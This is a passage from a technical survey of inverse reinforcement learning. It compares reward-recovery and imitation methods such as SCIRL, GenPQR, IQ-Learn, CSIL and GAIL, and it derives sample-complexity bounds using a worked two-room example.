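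Suppose the features in the two-room example record which room the agent is in. Starting from room 1 in world P, the expert's discounted totals are 1 for room 1 and 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 for room 2. A learner that begins by always pressing *a* never leaves room 1, so its totals are 2 and 0. In one version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the expert's totals minus the learner's, (−1, 1), become the next reward weights w. The optimal policy for these weights goes to room 2 and stays there. Its totals match the expert's, so the algorithm stops.

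The match constrains the weights only loosely. Any w with w(2) > w(1) would produce the same policy, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many parameter choices generally lead to matching totals. Osa and colleagues note that several policies can also share the same totals.

For an entropy-regularised expert, the loop has a cleaner form, which the later methods also build on. The learner looks for the reward that minimises

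L(r) = max_π [ Σ_{s,a} ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a) + λ H(π) ] − Σ_{s,a} ρ_E(s,a) r(s,a),

where H(π) is the policy's average entropy over the states it visits. This is min-max IRL: a maximum over policies inside a minimum over rewards. If π is the best policy for the current r, the slope of L with respect to r(s,a) is ρ_π(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a). The learner therefore raises the reward wherever the expert spends more time than π does, and lowers it wherever the expert spends less. Ho and Ermon show that the rewards act as prices on the requirement that the two occupancy measures agree. Each change of price calls for a new best policy, and finding one is a reinforcement learning problem.

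In this example, the expert presses its usual buttons 80% of the time in world P, with λ = 1 and a start in room 1. With a reward of zero, the learner presses buttons at random. Its occupancies for (1,a), (1,b), (2,a) and (2,b) are 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125, while the expert's are 0.12, 0.48, 0.32 and 0.08. The first update therefore raises r(1,b) and r(2,a) and lowers the other two rewards. With small enough steps, the loop converges to rewards of −0.83, 0.28, 0.83 and −0.28, in the same order.

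This reward is a fourth explanation of the same behaviour, alongside the three in the earlier table, and the loop reached it because of its starting guess. Both occupancy measures obey the same flow constraints, so no update moves the reward in a direction that amounts to shaping, and the loop keeps whatever shaping its first guess contained. Starting from zero, it returns the compatible reward with the smallest sum of squares, but there is no particular reason to think this is the expert's reward.

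Solving the inner problem also takes a lot of computation. When γ = 0.99, each pass is guaranteed to reduce the error in Q by only 1%, so cutting the error to a hundredth can take about 460 passes. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, 70 rounds would need more than 300 billion multiplications, compared with about 10 million for the inverse Bellman operator. In a driving simulator experiment in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012), 70 rounds of Abbeel and Ng's method took about 100 times as long as one run of the paper's own method, which has no inner loop.

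### Putting the dynamics into a classifier

Their method, SCIRL, moves the dynamics to the front. It needs the expert's state-action pairs, reward features φ, and an estimate of the feature totals that follow each action:

μ_E(s,a) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ],

where the agent starts in s, takes a, and then follows the expert's policy. If the reward is w·φ(s), then w·μ_E(s,a) is the value of taking a once and returning to the expert's policy. SCIRL trains a linear classifier with μ_E(s,a) as its input features. The weights that the classifier learns are also the weights of the reward.

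This works because a policy is optimal when no single deviation from it increases the return. If the classifier gives the expert's action the highest score in every state, the expert's policy meets that condition under the reward w·φ. In world P, μ_E in room 1 is (1, 1) for b and (1.5, 0.5) for a. In room 2 it is (0, 2) for a and (0.5, 1.5) for b. Both comparisons reduce to w(2) ≥ w(1), the condition derived from Ng and Russell's inequality. With the large-margin loss and a small penalty on the length of w, the classifier returns weights of −1 for room 1 and 1 for room 2.

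Estimating μ_E means evaluating one fixed policy, which is much easier than finding the best policy for each new reward. Klein and colleagues prove that, under the reward SCIRL returns, the expert's average shortfall from the optimum is at most

(C/(1 − γ)) · ( ε_Q + 2γ r_max ε_c/(1 − γ) ).

Here ε_c is the share of the expert's states that the classifier gets wrong, ε_Q measures the error from estimating μ_E, r_max is the largest absolute reward, and C is at least 1 and grows when other policies can reach states the expert rarely visits. The guarantee weakens quickly as γ rises. With γ = 0.99, a 1% classification error, a perfect estimate of μ_E and C = 1, the bound is 198 r_max, while the largest possible shortfall is 200 r_max.

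SCIRL's other weak point is that recordings of the expert give no direct estimate of μ_E for actions the expert never takes. Klein and colleagues suggest assuming that a wrong action wastes one step, so that μ_E(s,a) = γμ_E(s,π_E(s)). They acknowledge that their theorem does not cover this heuristic, although it did well in the driving simulator.

The heuristic does badly in the two-room example. Under it, the wrong buttons have totals (0.5, 0.5) in room 1 and (0, 1) in room 2, so the conditions become w(1) + w(2) ≥ 0 and w(2) ≥ 0. The classifier returns a reward of 1 in both rooms, which makes every policy optimal. Comparing the rooms requires knowing where the rejected buttons lead, and the heuristic replaces that information with a guess.

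In *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) account for the dynamics after training a classifier, which can be any classifier that produces scores. For each sampled transition, the learner uses the learned score table q to compute q(s,a) − γ max_{a′} q(s′,a′). It then fits a regression that predicts these values from s and a, and the fitted function is the reward. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* presents this method alongside SCIRL, which, unlike the cascade, restricts the scores to those that a reward of the chosen form could produce.

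That freedom makes the cascade simple, but the reward depends on which correct table the classifier learns. In the two rooms, for example, it could learn 1, 2, 4, 1 or 1, 2, 2, 1. If the transitions come only from the expert, the regression has no data for actions the expert didn't take, so the cascade needs heuristics again.

Piot and colleagues bring the dynamics in during training. Their 2014 method, RCAL, adds a penalty to the large-margin loss J(q):

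J(q) + (κ/N) Σ_j | q(s_j,a_j) − γ max_a q(s′_j,a) |.

The sum runs over N transitions sampled from the expert or any other policy, and κ weights the penalty. Each term is the size of the reward that q implies for one transition. RCAL therefore favours scores whose implied rewards are mostly near zero, on the assumption that the expert's real reward is sparse.

With one sample of each transition, the average penalty for the scores 1, 2, 4, 1 is 0.5 in world P and 1.5 in world P′. For 1, 2, 2, 1 it is 0.5 in both. The penalty makes the choice of scores depend on the world's transitions, as intended, but it can't distinguish between the two tables of scores in world P. This is because the penalty depends on the total size of the rewards, and one table implies a single reward of 2 while the other implies two rewards of 1.

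When transitions are random, the penalty also overstates the implied reward. If an action leads to two states equally often and the estimates are 1 and −1, the implied reward is zero but the average penalty is 1. The penalised loss is not convex, so training may stop at a suboptimal solution. Piot and colleagues minimise it by boosting, which adds up small classification trees (30 in the driving test), so the user does not have to choose features.

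RCAL returns a policy and uses the implied reward only to find it. This was an advantage when the learner had only expert transitions. Methods that return a reward need reinforcement learning to turn it into a policy, and in the driving test that step failed to converge because the data contained too little about other actions. RCAL still improved on plain classification. After Piot and colleagues added 100 recordings of random driving, each ten steps long, the reinforcement learning step worked and RCAL's lead over classification grew.

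### A classifier and a few regressions

For a softmax expert, the classifier's probabilities contain all that behaviour can reveal, so the remaining work is to pick one compatible reward and compute it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut ask the user to state the choice openly, as a normalisation:

Σ_a ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) for every state s.

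The user supplies the reference policy ν and the function g. If ν always takes one action and g is zero, that action is Magnac and Thesmar's anchor action. A uniform ν fixes the average reward in each state.

Averaging Cao and colleagues' formula for the compatible rewards over ν, with λ = 1, and setting the result equal to g(s) gives an equation for the free value function v:

−v(s) = Σ_a ν(a|s) [ log π_E(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) (−v(s′)) ].

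This is the equation for the value of following ν when the reward is log π_E − g. The unknown v is therefore the negative of that value, which ordinary policy evaluation can compute.

The algorithm, GenPQR, has two stages. A probabilistic classifier first estimates log π_E. A series of regressions then learns the action values of ν from sampled transitions, with each round using the previous round's values to build its targets. With Q_ν denoting the final values, the reward is Q_ν(s,a) − Σ_{a′} ν(a′|s) Q_ν(s,a′) + g(s). The learner never has to search for an optimal policy.

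For the 80% expert in world P, three normalisations give three familiar results.

| Normalisation | r(1,a) | r(1,b) | r(2,a) | r(2,b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button a earns 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |
| Average reward is 0 in both rooms | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Average reward is 0 in room 1 and 2.77 in room 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 |

The classifier is the same in every row. To recover the reward of an expert who likes being in room 2, the user must already know how much more room 2 is worth.

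Sometimes other data can supply this knowledge. If a separate data set records states and average outcomes under the expert's own policy, the user can set ν = π_E and estimate g from the outcomes. Van der Laan and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 20 actions. With 5,000 outcome recordings, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.210, compared with 0.443 for GenPQR with a correct anchor action and 2.253 for DeepPQR, an earlier anchor-based method. DeepPQR learns its anchor values only from transitions that include the anchor action, which become scarce as the number of actions grows, while GenPQR's regressions use every transition.

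GenPQR works poorly when the expert is nearly deterministic. A small error in a tiny probability causes a large error in its logarithm, and the error bound contains a factor of 1/√p, where p is the smallest action probability. The factor is 2.2 for p = 0.2 and 100 for p = 0.0001. The data must also cover the actions that the reference policy ν takes and the states it reaches, so a convenient ν is a poor choice if the expert rarely behaves like it.

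### One table for the policy and the reward

*IQ-Learn* drops the separate search for a reward and learns a single table q. The softmax formulas turn q into a policy and state values V, and the soft version of the inverse Bellman operator gives the reward. Substituting that reward into the min-max objective removes the inner maximum, because the best attainable value is simply the value of the starting states:

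L(q) = (1 − γ) Σ_s p₀(s) V(s) − Σ_{s,a} ρ_E(s,a) [ q(s,a) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

The learner can estimate every term from recorded starts and transitions, so it needs no model of P and no inner loop.

But look at what happens along a single long recording. The term γV(s′) from one step cancels against part of the next step, all the way back to the start. What remains, apart from the factor 1 − γ, is

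−λ Σ_t γ^t log π_q(a_t|s_t),

where π_q is the softmax policy of q. This is the loss of behavioural cloning with less weight on later steps. If q is free and the objective contains nothing else, the learner is cloning the expert, and the reward it reads off is whichever one its q happens to imply. P starts to matter when the objective also penalises the implied reward, as Ho and Ermon's general formulation allows.

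Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, start from cloning deliberately. Their method, CSIL, first fits a policy π_C to the demonstrations while holding it close to a prior policy p, normally the uniform one. It then fixes the reward as

r(s,a) = λ ( log π_C(a|s) − log p(a|s) )

and improves the policy by reinforcement learning. Where the clone has learned to prefer the expert's actions, these earn a positive reward and the others a negative one. In states far from the demonstrations the clone should equal the prior, and every action then earns zero.

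Suppose that in room 1 of world P′ the clone presses b 80% of the time. It has no data from room 2, so it presses each button there half the time. With λ = 1, the rewards in room 1 are 0.47 for b and −0.92 for a, and both rewards in room 2 are zero. An agent that maximises this reward stays in room 1. In room 2 it always presses a, which leads back to room 1, whereas the clone presses a only half the time.

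This happens only if the entropy weight falls. At the original λ, with the prior in place, the clone is already optimal in both rooms, so reinforcement learning would leave it unchanged. Watson and colleagues therefore use a smaller weight in the second stage. They report that *IQ-Learn* and a similar method lack this consistency. When they started those methods from a cloned policy, the randomly initialised rewards quickly made the learner unlearn it.

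CSIL depends on the quality of the clone. Away from the data, ordinary neural networks often become confident rather than falling back to the prior, so the reward can be wrongly large there. Watson and colleagues had to design a network that falls back to the prior more reliably. In an image-based assembly task where the clone failed despite many demonstrations, CSIL also failed. Watson and colleagues also say that CSIL aims to recover only a version of the true reward that is shaped by the environment in which the expert acted.

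### Using IRL's objective without keeping the reward

Ho and Ermon go further in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), treating the reward as disposable. They add a penalty on the reward to the min-max objective and prove that running IRL and then reinforcement learning is equivalent to minimising a distance between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's, minus an entropy bonus. The penalty determines which distance is minimised. If it permits only rewards that are weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, the distance is the Euclidean distance between the learner's and expert's feature totals, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. With Syed and colleagues' non-negative weights, it is the learner's largest shortfall on any single basic reward.

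GAIL uses a penalty that turns the search for a reward into a classification problem. A classifier estimates whether state-action pairs came from the expert or the learner. The learner runs its policy in the environment, receives higher rewards for pairs that the classifier attributes to the expert, and updates the policy with a reinforcement learning step. Training alternates between classifier and policy updates. Information about the dynamics comes only from the learner's own experience, so GAIL needs access to the environment or a simulator throughout training.

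With unlimited data, the best classifier assigns a state-action pair the probability ρ_E(s,a)/(ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a)) of coming from the expert. In world P, if the deterministic expert and a learner that always presses a both start in room 1, the classifier assigns probability 1 to pressing b in room 1 and 0 to pressing a there, and the learner switches to b. Once the two occupancy measures agree, the probability is one half for every pair the expert or learner visits, so the reward is the same everywhere the learner goes. A perfectly successful run of GAIL thus produces a good policy, but the final classifier contains no information about what the expert wanted.

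The alternation is also hard to get right. Watson and colleagues found that adversarial methods struggled on tasks with a 27-dimensional robot hand unless the user regularised and tuned them carefully.

### Why every cloned policy comes with a reward

The cancellation in *IQ-Learn*'s objective is an instance of a more general result. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) compares min-max IRL with maximum likelihood on undiscounted tasks of T steps, where the reward must come from a given class. In the likelihood version, the learner tries a reward r, computes its softmax-optimal policy π_r, and scores r by the probability π_r gives to the expert's actions.

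The softmax formula says that λ log π_r(a|s) equals r(s,a), plus the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Adding this up along a recording gives

−λ Σ_t log π_r(a_t|s_t) = J(r) − Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) + Σ_t δ_t,

where J(r) is the best attainable regularised value. The left side is the likelihood loss and J(r) − Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) is the min-max loss. Each δ_t is the value of the state that came next minus its expected value. It measures luck. One such term covers the starting state, whose value may differ from the average start.

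Luck averages out to zero, so the min-max IRL and maximum likelihood losses are equal in expectation and have the same minimisers. On a finite recording, they are equal if nothing is random, since every δ_t is then zero, but they can differ if transitions are random. Suppose a faulty button leads to each of two rooms half the time, and the rooms are worth 2 and 4. If 7 of 10 recorded presses led to the better room, the average δ is 3.4 − 3 = 0.4. Min-max IRL fits where the expert went, including the effects of luck, while maximum likelihood fits only what the expert chose in each state it reached.

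Despite this apparent advantage, the maximum likelihood loss may be harder to minimize than the min-max loss. The min-max loss is convex because J(r) is convex in r. The likelihood loss also includes the luck terms, which subtract one convex function from another and can make it nonconvex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the likelihood loss is not convex in general when transitions are random, and they leave open whether it can be minimized efficiently.

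Their theorem also goes from policies to rewards. Given any class of policies with bounded log-probabilities, each policy π can be turned into the reward λ log π. Behavioural cloning, which is maximum likelihood over the policies, is then equivalent to min-max IRL over these rewards, both on finite data and in expectation, even if the transitions are random. This holds because the reward λ log π gives every state a value of zero, as with the expert who likes its usual buttons wherever they lead, so no luck terms arise. Behavioural cloning therefore solves this IRL problem without using P.

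There is therefore always some reward that explains a policy. If we clone a softmax expert, the logarithm of the clone's probabilities is a reward that explains the clone. For a deterministic expert, a reward of 1 for each of its actions is enough. If IRL only required finding some reward under which the policy is optimal, it would be no harder than cloning.

Van der Laan and colleagues point out that the reward log π_E is enough to compare policies as long as P and γ stay fixed, because all compatible rewards agree on how plans from the same state compare.

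But the theorem does not show that λ log π_E is the expert's reward, and an expert who cares about reaching room 2 has a different reward. The equivalence holds because the reward class was built from the policies. If the class is chosen for other reasons, such as weighted sums of a few driving features, IRL amounts to cloning restricted to the policies that planning with those rewards could produce. This restriction adds information if the expert does plan this way, and computing those policies requires P again.

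### Text generation, where the dynamics are known

Writing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time is a decision problem with known, deterministic transitions P. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token appended. The only possible source of randomness in the environment is the prompt, and a learner can remove it by averaging the values of the starting states over the recorded prompts.

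A language model trained by maximum likelihood to predict the next token of human text is a behavioural clone of the people who wrote it. By the equivalence theorem, it has also solved a min-max IRL problem in which the reward for each token is λ times the logarithm of the token's probability. The reward for a complete reply is λ times the logarithm of the reply's probability.

Suppose that after some prompt the writers continue with "very" 80% of the time and "not" 20%, and that "good" follows either word half the time. With λ = 1, the free reward totals log 0.4 = −0.92 for "very good" and log 0.1 = −2.30 for "not good". Any compatible reward must keep this difference of 1.39 between the two replies, provided that a finished text has no further value, but it can divide each total differently between the words. The free reward gives −0.22 for "very" and −0.69 for "good". A reward of zero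 for "very" and −0.92 for the "good" that completes the reply fits equally well. Even someone who knew P perfectly could not tell from it whether the writers cared about each word or only about the finished reply.

Some IRL methods still require a lot of computation. With a reward for complete replies, the min-max loss contains the logarithm of a sum over all possible replies, which has about 10⁴⁷ terms for ten-token replies and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Cloning normalises one token at a time, so a recorded ten-token reply needs only ten sums of 50,000 terms each. Writing the reward as λ log π avoids the sum over all replies because it makes the value of every unfinished text zero.

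The interpretation of that reward still depends on the model of the expert. If half the writers misspell a word, the misspelling gets the same reward as the correct spelling. An entropy-regularised writer with this reward would be indifferent between the two, but a writer who wanted to spell the word correctly and didn't know how would produce the same text.

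## How much data each problem needs

A learner with a finite recording can only estimate π_E, and errors in that estimate carry over to any reward computed from it. For imitation, small errors can cause a surprisingly large loss in performance.

### Compounding errors

A cloned policy's mistakes can compound, because a single mistake can take it to states missing from the recordings. Suppose the expert starts in room 2 of world P and earns 1 for every step that begins there. It always presses *a*, which keeps it in room 2, so the recordings never show room 1. A learner that presses *b* once by mistake ends up in room 1, where it has no data and must guess. If it guesses *a*, it never gets back to room 2.

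If a learner has probability ε of making a mistake at each of H steps, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^{t−1}. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the learner then loses at most H − t + 1, the most it could earn from that step on. With ε = 0.001, the expected loss is at most 4.9 for H = 100 and 18.8 for H = 200, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the loss. A learner that recovered after each mistake would lose only about 0.1 and 0.2, respectively. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, trace this argument to a 2010 paper by Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell.

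Errors do not always compound. If the recordings start in room 1, they show the expert pressing b there, so a learner that strays from room 2 into room 1 can copy that action to return.

### How many recordings cloning needs

Ross and Bagnell take the error rate as given. Rajaraman and colleagues instead ask how the loss depends on n, the number of independent recordings. They assume |S| states, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. The expert is deterministic but may act differently in the same state at different steps. The cloner copies the expert wherever the recordings show the same state at the same step, so it can lose reward only after it reaches a state that the recordings don't cover at that step.

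A short calculation gives an explicit bound. If the expert is in some state at step t with probability p, all n recordings miss that state with probability (1−p)^n. The state therefore adds p(1−p)^n to the chance of being somewhere unrecorded, which is never more than 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. Summing over states gives at most |S|/(en) for each step, and multiplying by the rewards still to come gives an expected loss of at most

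|S| H(H+1) / (2en).

With 1,000 states and 100 steps, about 372,000 recordings guarantee an expected loss of no more than 5 out of a possible 100. This is a worst-case figure, and if the expert visits only 50 states, 50 replaces 1,000 in the calculation and about 19,000 recordings are enough.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the loss scales as |S|H²/n, and that in the worst case no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The limit applies even to a learner that can query the expert during n episodes, as DAgger does. In the hardest tasks, the learner reaches states where it has no information about the expert's action or where any action leads.

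Knowing P can reduce the loss. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm, MIMIC-MD, splits the recordings into two halves and copies the expert's action wherever the first half shows it. For the remaining states, it uses P to compute how often each candidate policy would reach each state and action after entering one of those states. It then picks the candidate whose frequencies best match the second half. Its loss is of order |S|H^{3/2}/n, which is smaller than without P by a factor of √H, or 10 when H = 100.

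*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that this algorithm can run efficiently and that H^{3/2}/n is unavoidable with as few as three states. It also shows that assuming the expert is optimal can help, but only if the learner knows P. In three-state tasks with a reward only at the last step, a learner that knows P and makes this assumption loses only on the order of 1/n, however long the task.

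So the dynamics are useful for imitation too. If an IRL method is given P and a behavioral cloning method isn't, comparing them mixes the effect of inferring a reward with the effect of having more information.

### Does the length of the task have to matter?

Part of the H² arises because the expert may act differently at every step, so the learner has H|S| separate actions to learn. Foster and colleagues instead let the learner choose from any class of policies Π that contains the expert's policy, and assume that an episode's total reward lies between 0 and R. They count the episodes in which the learner departs from the expert at least once, rather than the individual mistakes.

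For deterministic policies, the idea takes a few lines. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert somewhere in a share η of episodes. It agrees with all n recordings with probability (1−η)^n, which is at most e^{−ηn}. The chance that any of the |Π| policies is this bad and still fits the recordings is at most |Π|e^{−ηn}. Setting this equal to a small number δ gives η = log(|Π|/δ)/n. In all other episodes the learner does exactly what the expert does, so with probability at least 1 − δ it loses at most

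R log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The number of steps does not appear in this bound. With 1,000 states, five actions and policies that do not change over time, log|Π| is 1,000 × log 5, or about 1,609. For δ = 0.05, about 32,000 recordings then keep the loss below 5% of R, whether the task lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If the policy may change at each of 100 steps, log|Π| is 100 times larger. If R also equals H, the bound again grows with the square of the number of steps, in agreement with Rajaraman and colleagues.

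Foster and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for cloning with the likelihood loss, including for classes as large as neural networks. For experts who randomise, the gap between the learner's and the expert's performance shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n. This seems to contradict the bound of |S|H² log(n)/n that Rajaraman and colleagues give for such experts.

In a one-step task, an expert presses a or b with equal probability, earning 1 for a and nothing for b. After 100 recordings, the clone's probability of pressing a is typically off by 0.05, so it earns 0.05 more or less than the expert on average. Over many sets of recordings, the expected loss is zero. Rajaraman and colleagues bound this expected loss. Foster and colleagues bound the loss from the one set of recordings the learner actually has, which is more relevant to someone about to deploy a cloned policy.

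### What the feasible reward set requires in addition

Cloning needs only the expert's actions, while the feasible reward set also depends on where the rejected actions lead, as *Offline Inverse RL* notes. Learning dynamics can take much more data than learning actions. One observation of a deterministic expert in a state reveals its action there. But if button a in room 1 is faulty and leads to each room half the time, estimating that probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 9,600 presses, and halving the error takes four times as many. The bounds for reward sets contain the factor 1/ε² for the same reason. If an observer knows that the wiring is reliable, four presses are enough to determine P and the feasible set exactly.

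*Offline Inverse RL* works out what can be known about the reward when the only data are recordings of a deterministic expert. It identifies the rewards that are feasible under all dynamics consistent with the data, and those that are feasible under at least one. The true feasible set contains the first set and lies within the second.

Discouragingly, a reward is certain to be feasible only if it gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. This is because an untried action might lead to the same next state as the expert's action, and then only their immediate rewards could differ.

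Suppose the reward is 0.5 for pressing *a* in room 1, 2 for pressing *a* in room 2, and 0 otherwise. In world P, pressing *b* in room 1 is worth 2 and pressing *a* there is worth 1.5, so the expert gives up 0.5 now to get to room 2. But if *a* also led to room 2, it would be worth 2.5 and the expert would be wrong to press *b*. An observer who has only the expert's recordings can't confirm this reward, because they don't show where *a* leads from room 1, even though the reward describes the forward-looking behaviour that IRL is supposed to detect. *Offline Inverse RL* concludes that the restriction brings IRL closer to behavioural cloning. Once the observer learns that *a* leads somewhere other than room 2, some rewards of this kind can be confirmed.

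### Measuring the distance between two reward sets

An estimate of the feasible set is itself a set, so measuring its accuracy requires a distance between sets. Most of this research uses the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the closest reward in the other.

Suppose rewards depend only on the room and lie between −1 and 1. The feasible set is r(2) ≥ r(1) in world P and r(1) ≥ r(2) in world P′. The reward with r(1) = −1 and r(2) = 1 is feasible in P. The closest reward feasible in P′ is zero in both rooms, which differs from it by 1 in each room. No reward in either set is further than this from the other set, so the Hausdorff distance between the sets is 1. An observer that confuses the two worlds makes an error of this size, even if it knows the expert's policy exactly.

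Researchers also have to define the distance between two individual rewards, and they do so in different ways. According to *Offline Inverse RL*, Alberto Maria Metelli and co-authors compared the optimal action-values that the rewards produce in 2021, and the rewards themselves in 2023. David Lindner and co-authors (2022) measured how much value an agent can lose by planning with the estimated problem instead of the true one.

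The choice of distance measure affects what a bound means. Zhao and colleagues construct pairs of problems whose distance is 0 by Lindner's measure but 1 by their own, because Lindner's measure doesn't properly account for errors in the estimated dynamics.

Both Metelli papers assume a simulator that lets the observer try any action in any state. *Offline Inverse RL* reports that the 2021 method needs on the order of |S||A|/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples, where ε is the permitted error. The 2023 paper, for tasks of H steps, proves matching upper and lower bounds of order

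H³|S||A| (|S| + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. Lindner's observer has no simulator and has to reach each state by acting. *Offline Inverse RL* puts its requirement at H⁵|S||A|/ε² episodes, whereas Zhao and colleagues derive H⁴|S|²|A|/ε² from the proof after requiring accuracy for all value tables.

### Learning all the rewards at once

Zhao and colleagues' offline algorithm uses episodes already collected by some behaviour policy to estimate the reward mapping from values V and shortfalls A to feasible rewards. The data must also include, for each step, either the expert's action or a label for whether the recorded action is one the expert would take. If the expert collected the data, no extra labels are needed. Each step has its own tables, but the notation below omits this.

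1. For each state and action, the algorithm counts how often each next state followed. These shares form the estimate P̂.
2. It lists the actions that the expert takes in each state.
3. It computes a penalty b(s,a), which is larger for actions that are rare in the data or have less predictable results. If the data contain the action n(s,a) times and the next state's value has variance v, the main part is about √(v log N/n(s,a)).
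4. For any V and A, it returns the reward V(s) − Σ_{s′} P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) − A(s,a) − b(s,a), with the shortfall set to zero for the expert's own actions.

Suppose a faulty button is equally likely to lead to a room worth 2 or a room worth 4. The variance is 1, so ignoring log N and constants, the penalty is about 0.1 after 100 presses and 0.01 after 10,000.

N is the number of value tables needed to approximate every V under consideration. For one fixed V, N is 1, so log N is zero. For all possible tables, log N is about |S|, ignoring logarithmic factors, because the estimate P̂ must then give accurate averages for every possible table.

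The penalty keeps each estimated reward r̂ at or below r, the reward that the true mapping gives for the same V and A. A policy that is optimal under r̂ therefore has at least as high a value under r as under r̂. Its value under r̂ is also at least as high as the expert's. So if the expert's value is at most ε lower under r̂ than under r, the policy's value under r is at most ε below the expert's. This guarantee holds for each choice of V and A, but it doesn't identify the choice that matches the expert's own reward.

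When the data are the expert's own recordings, the algorithm needs on the order of

H³|S| log N / ε²

episodes for small ε. The error here is the gap between the expert's values under r and r̂, averaged over the states the expert visits and taken for the worst V, A and step. Rewards for actions the expert never takes do not enter this average, so they may be far too low.

To evaluate some other policy, the offline algorithm needs on the order of H⁴|S|C* log N/ε² episodes. The coverage measure C* is the ratio of how often that policy takes each action to how often the data contain it, averaged over states and steps. If the observer can explore and ask the expert for labels, H⁴|S||A| log N/ε² episodes are enough to cover every policy at once. The online algorithm first explores without a reward, then collects data with the resulting policy and runs the offline algorithm on a subset of that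 data.

The online theorem applies only when the error ε is at most H⁻⁹(|S||A|)⁻⁶, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹³ even for two rooms, two buttons and ten steps. It shows how the data requirement grows once errors are that small, but it is little help in estimating how many episodes a practical project would need.

Zhao and colleagues also prove lower bounds of order H²|S|C* min(|S|,|A|)/ε² offline and H³|S||A| min(|S|,|A|)/ε² online. These match the upper bounds up to powers of H and logarithms if there are at least as many actions as states, but most problems have far more states than actions. With 1,000 states and five actions, the upper and lower bounds differ by a further factor of 200.

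Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is, in a certain sense, not much harder than standard reinforcement learning. Apart from log N, their offline bound resembles the bound for learning a good policy from recorded data with known rewards, because both approaches estimate P by counting and penalise uncertain actions, though IRL does so for many possible rewards at once. The conclusion seems justified, but it compares IRL with reinforcement learning, which, unlike behavioural cloning, also has to learn the consequences of actions.

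### Separating expert data from exploration

Expert demonstrations are often much harder to collect than other data about the environment, so a single total can hide how many demonstrations a method needs. *Offline Inverse RL* counts the two kinds of data separately. Its first algorithm, IRLO, uses demonstrations to learn which actions the expert takes and which states it visits, and a second data set to learn the transition model P.

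The required number of expert recordings does not depend on ε, because the expert is deterministic and the observer only has to see each state the expert visits once. If the expert reaches a state in 1% of episodes, about 300 recordings are enough to include that state at least once with 95% probability. The required amount of exploratory data grows with 1/ε² and is at most of order H⁴|S|²|A|/ε², plus a term for rarely visited states and actions.

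These bounds apply to the error in estimating the two sets that bracket the feasible set, so a low error does not mean that the two sets are close to each other. If the exploratory data never include some action, a gap between them remains even with unlimited recordings.

A more cautious algorithm, PIRLO, ensures with high probability that the true feasible set also lies between the two estimated sets. This adds a term that grows with H⁶. In return, an observer can classify a reward proposed by any other IRL method as feasible, infeasible or undecided. Checking one reward takes time of order H|S|²|A| log|S|. *Offline Inverse RL* applies the check to highway driving data with interpretable rewards.

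### Recovering one reward from a restricted class

All of these bounds grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for camera images or continuous positions. *Offline Inverse RL* leaves such problems to future work. One way to avoid this is to assume the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, so the observer only has to learn d weights.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses this case for an entropy-regularised expert and an observer who knows P. It measures imitation error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the expert's trajectories, of the log-ratio of the expert's probability of producing the trajectory to the learner's. If transitions are deterministic and the reward class contains a reward that explains the expert, classical large-sample theory predicts an average divergence of d/(2n) for d features and n recordings.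 With ten features and 500 recordings, that is 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

The paper proves that the divergence also falls like 1/n for finite samples, once n passes a threshold. Earlier bounds for IRL fell only like 1/√n and depended quadratically on the number of steps. The new bound doesn't require the expert to visit every state, and it still holds if no reward in the class explains the expert exactly. In that case, the learner approaches the best imitation in the class.

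The squared error in the reward's weights also falls like 1/n, but this measure weights errors in proportion to how strongly they affect the IRL loss. The result is easy to misread because an error that hardly changes behaviour adds little to the total.

In a single choice between two buttons with λ = 1, the only unknown is the gap between their values. If the expert presses its usual button with probability p, the gap estimated from n choices has a standard error of about 1/√(n p(1−p)). For an expert who presses its usual button 80% of the time, 625 choices reduce this error to 0.1. For an expert who presses the wrong button once in 10,000 times, the same accuracy takes about a million choices. Yet the squared error weighted by p(1−p) is about 1/n for both experts.

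Imitation gives the opposite ranking. A recording of 625 choices by the nearly perfect expert probably contains no wrong presses, so a clone trained on it always presses the usual button and differs from the expert once in 10,000 choices. The observer can copy this expert almost perfectly while knowing very little about how strong its preference is.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no estimator can beat the 1/n rate for the weighted squared error. Their lower bound is proportional to λd/n and holds even for an observer who already roughly knows the weights. The upper bound matches it, up to logarithmic factors, when transitions are deterministic and the class contains the right reward. With random transitions, the upper bound can be larger. Maximum likelihood might close the gap, but its loss may not be convex, and nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the best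 rate.

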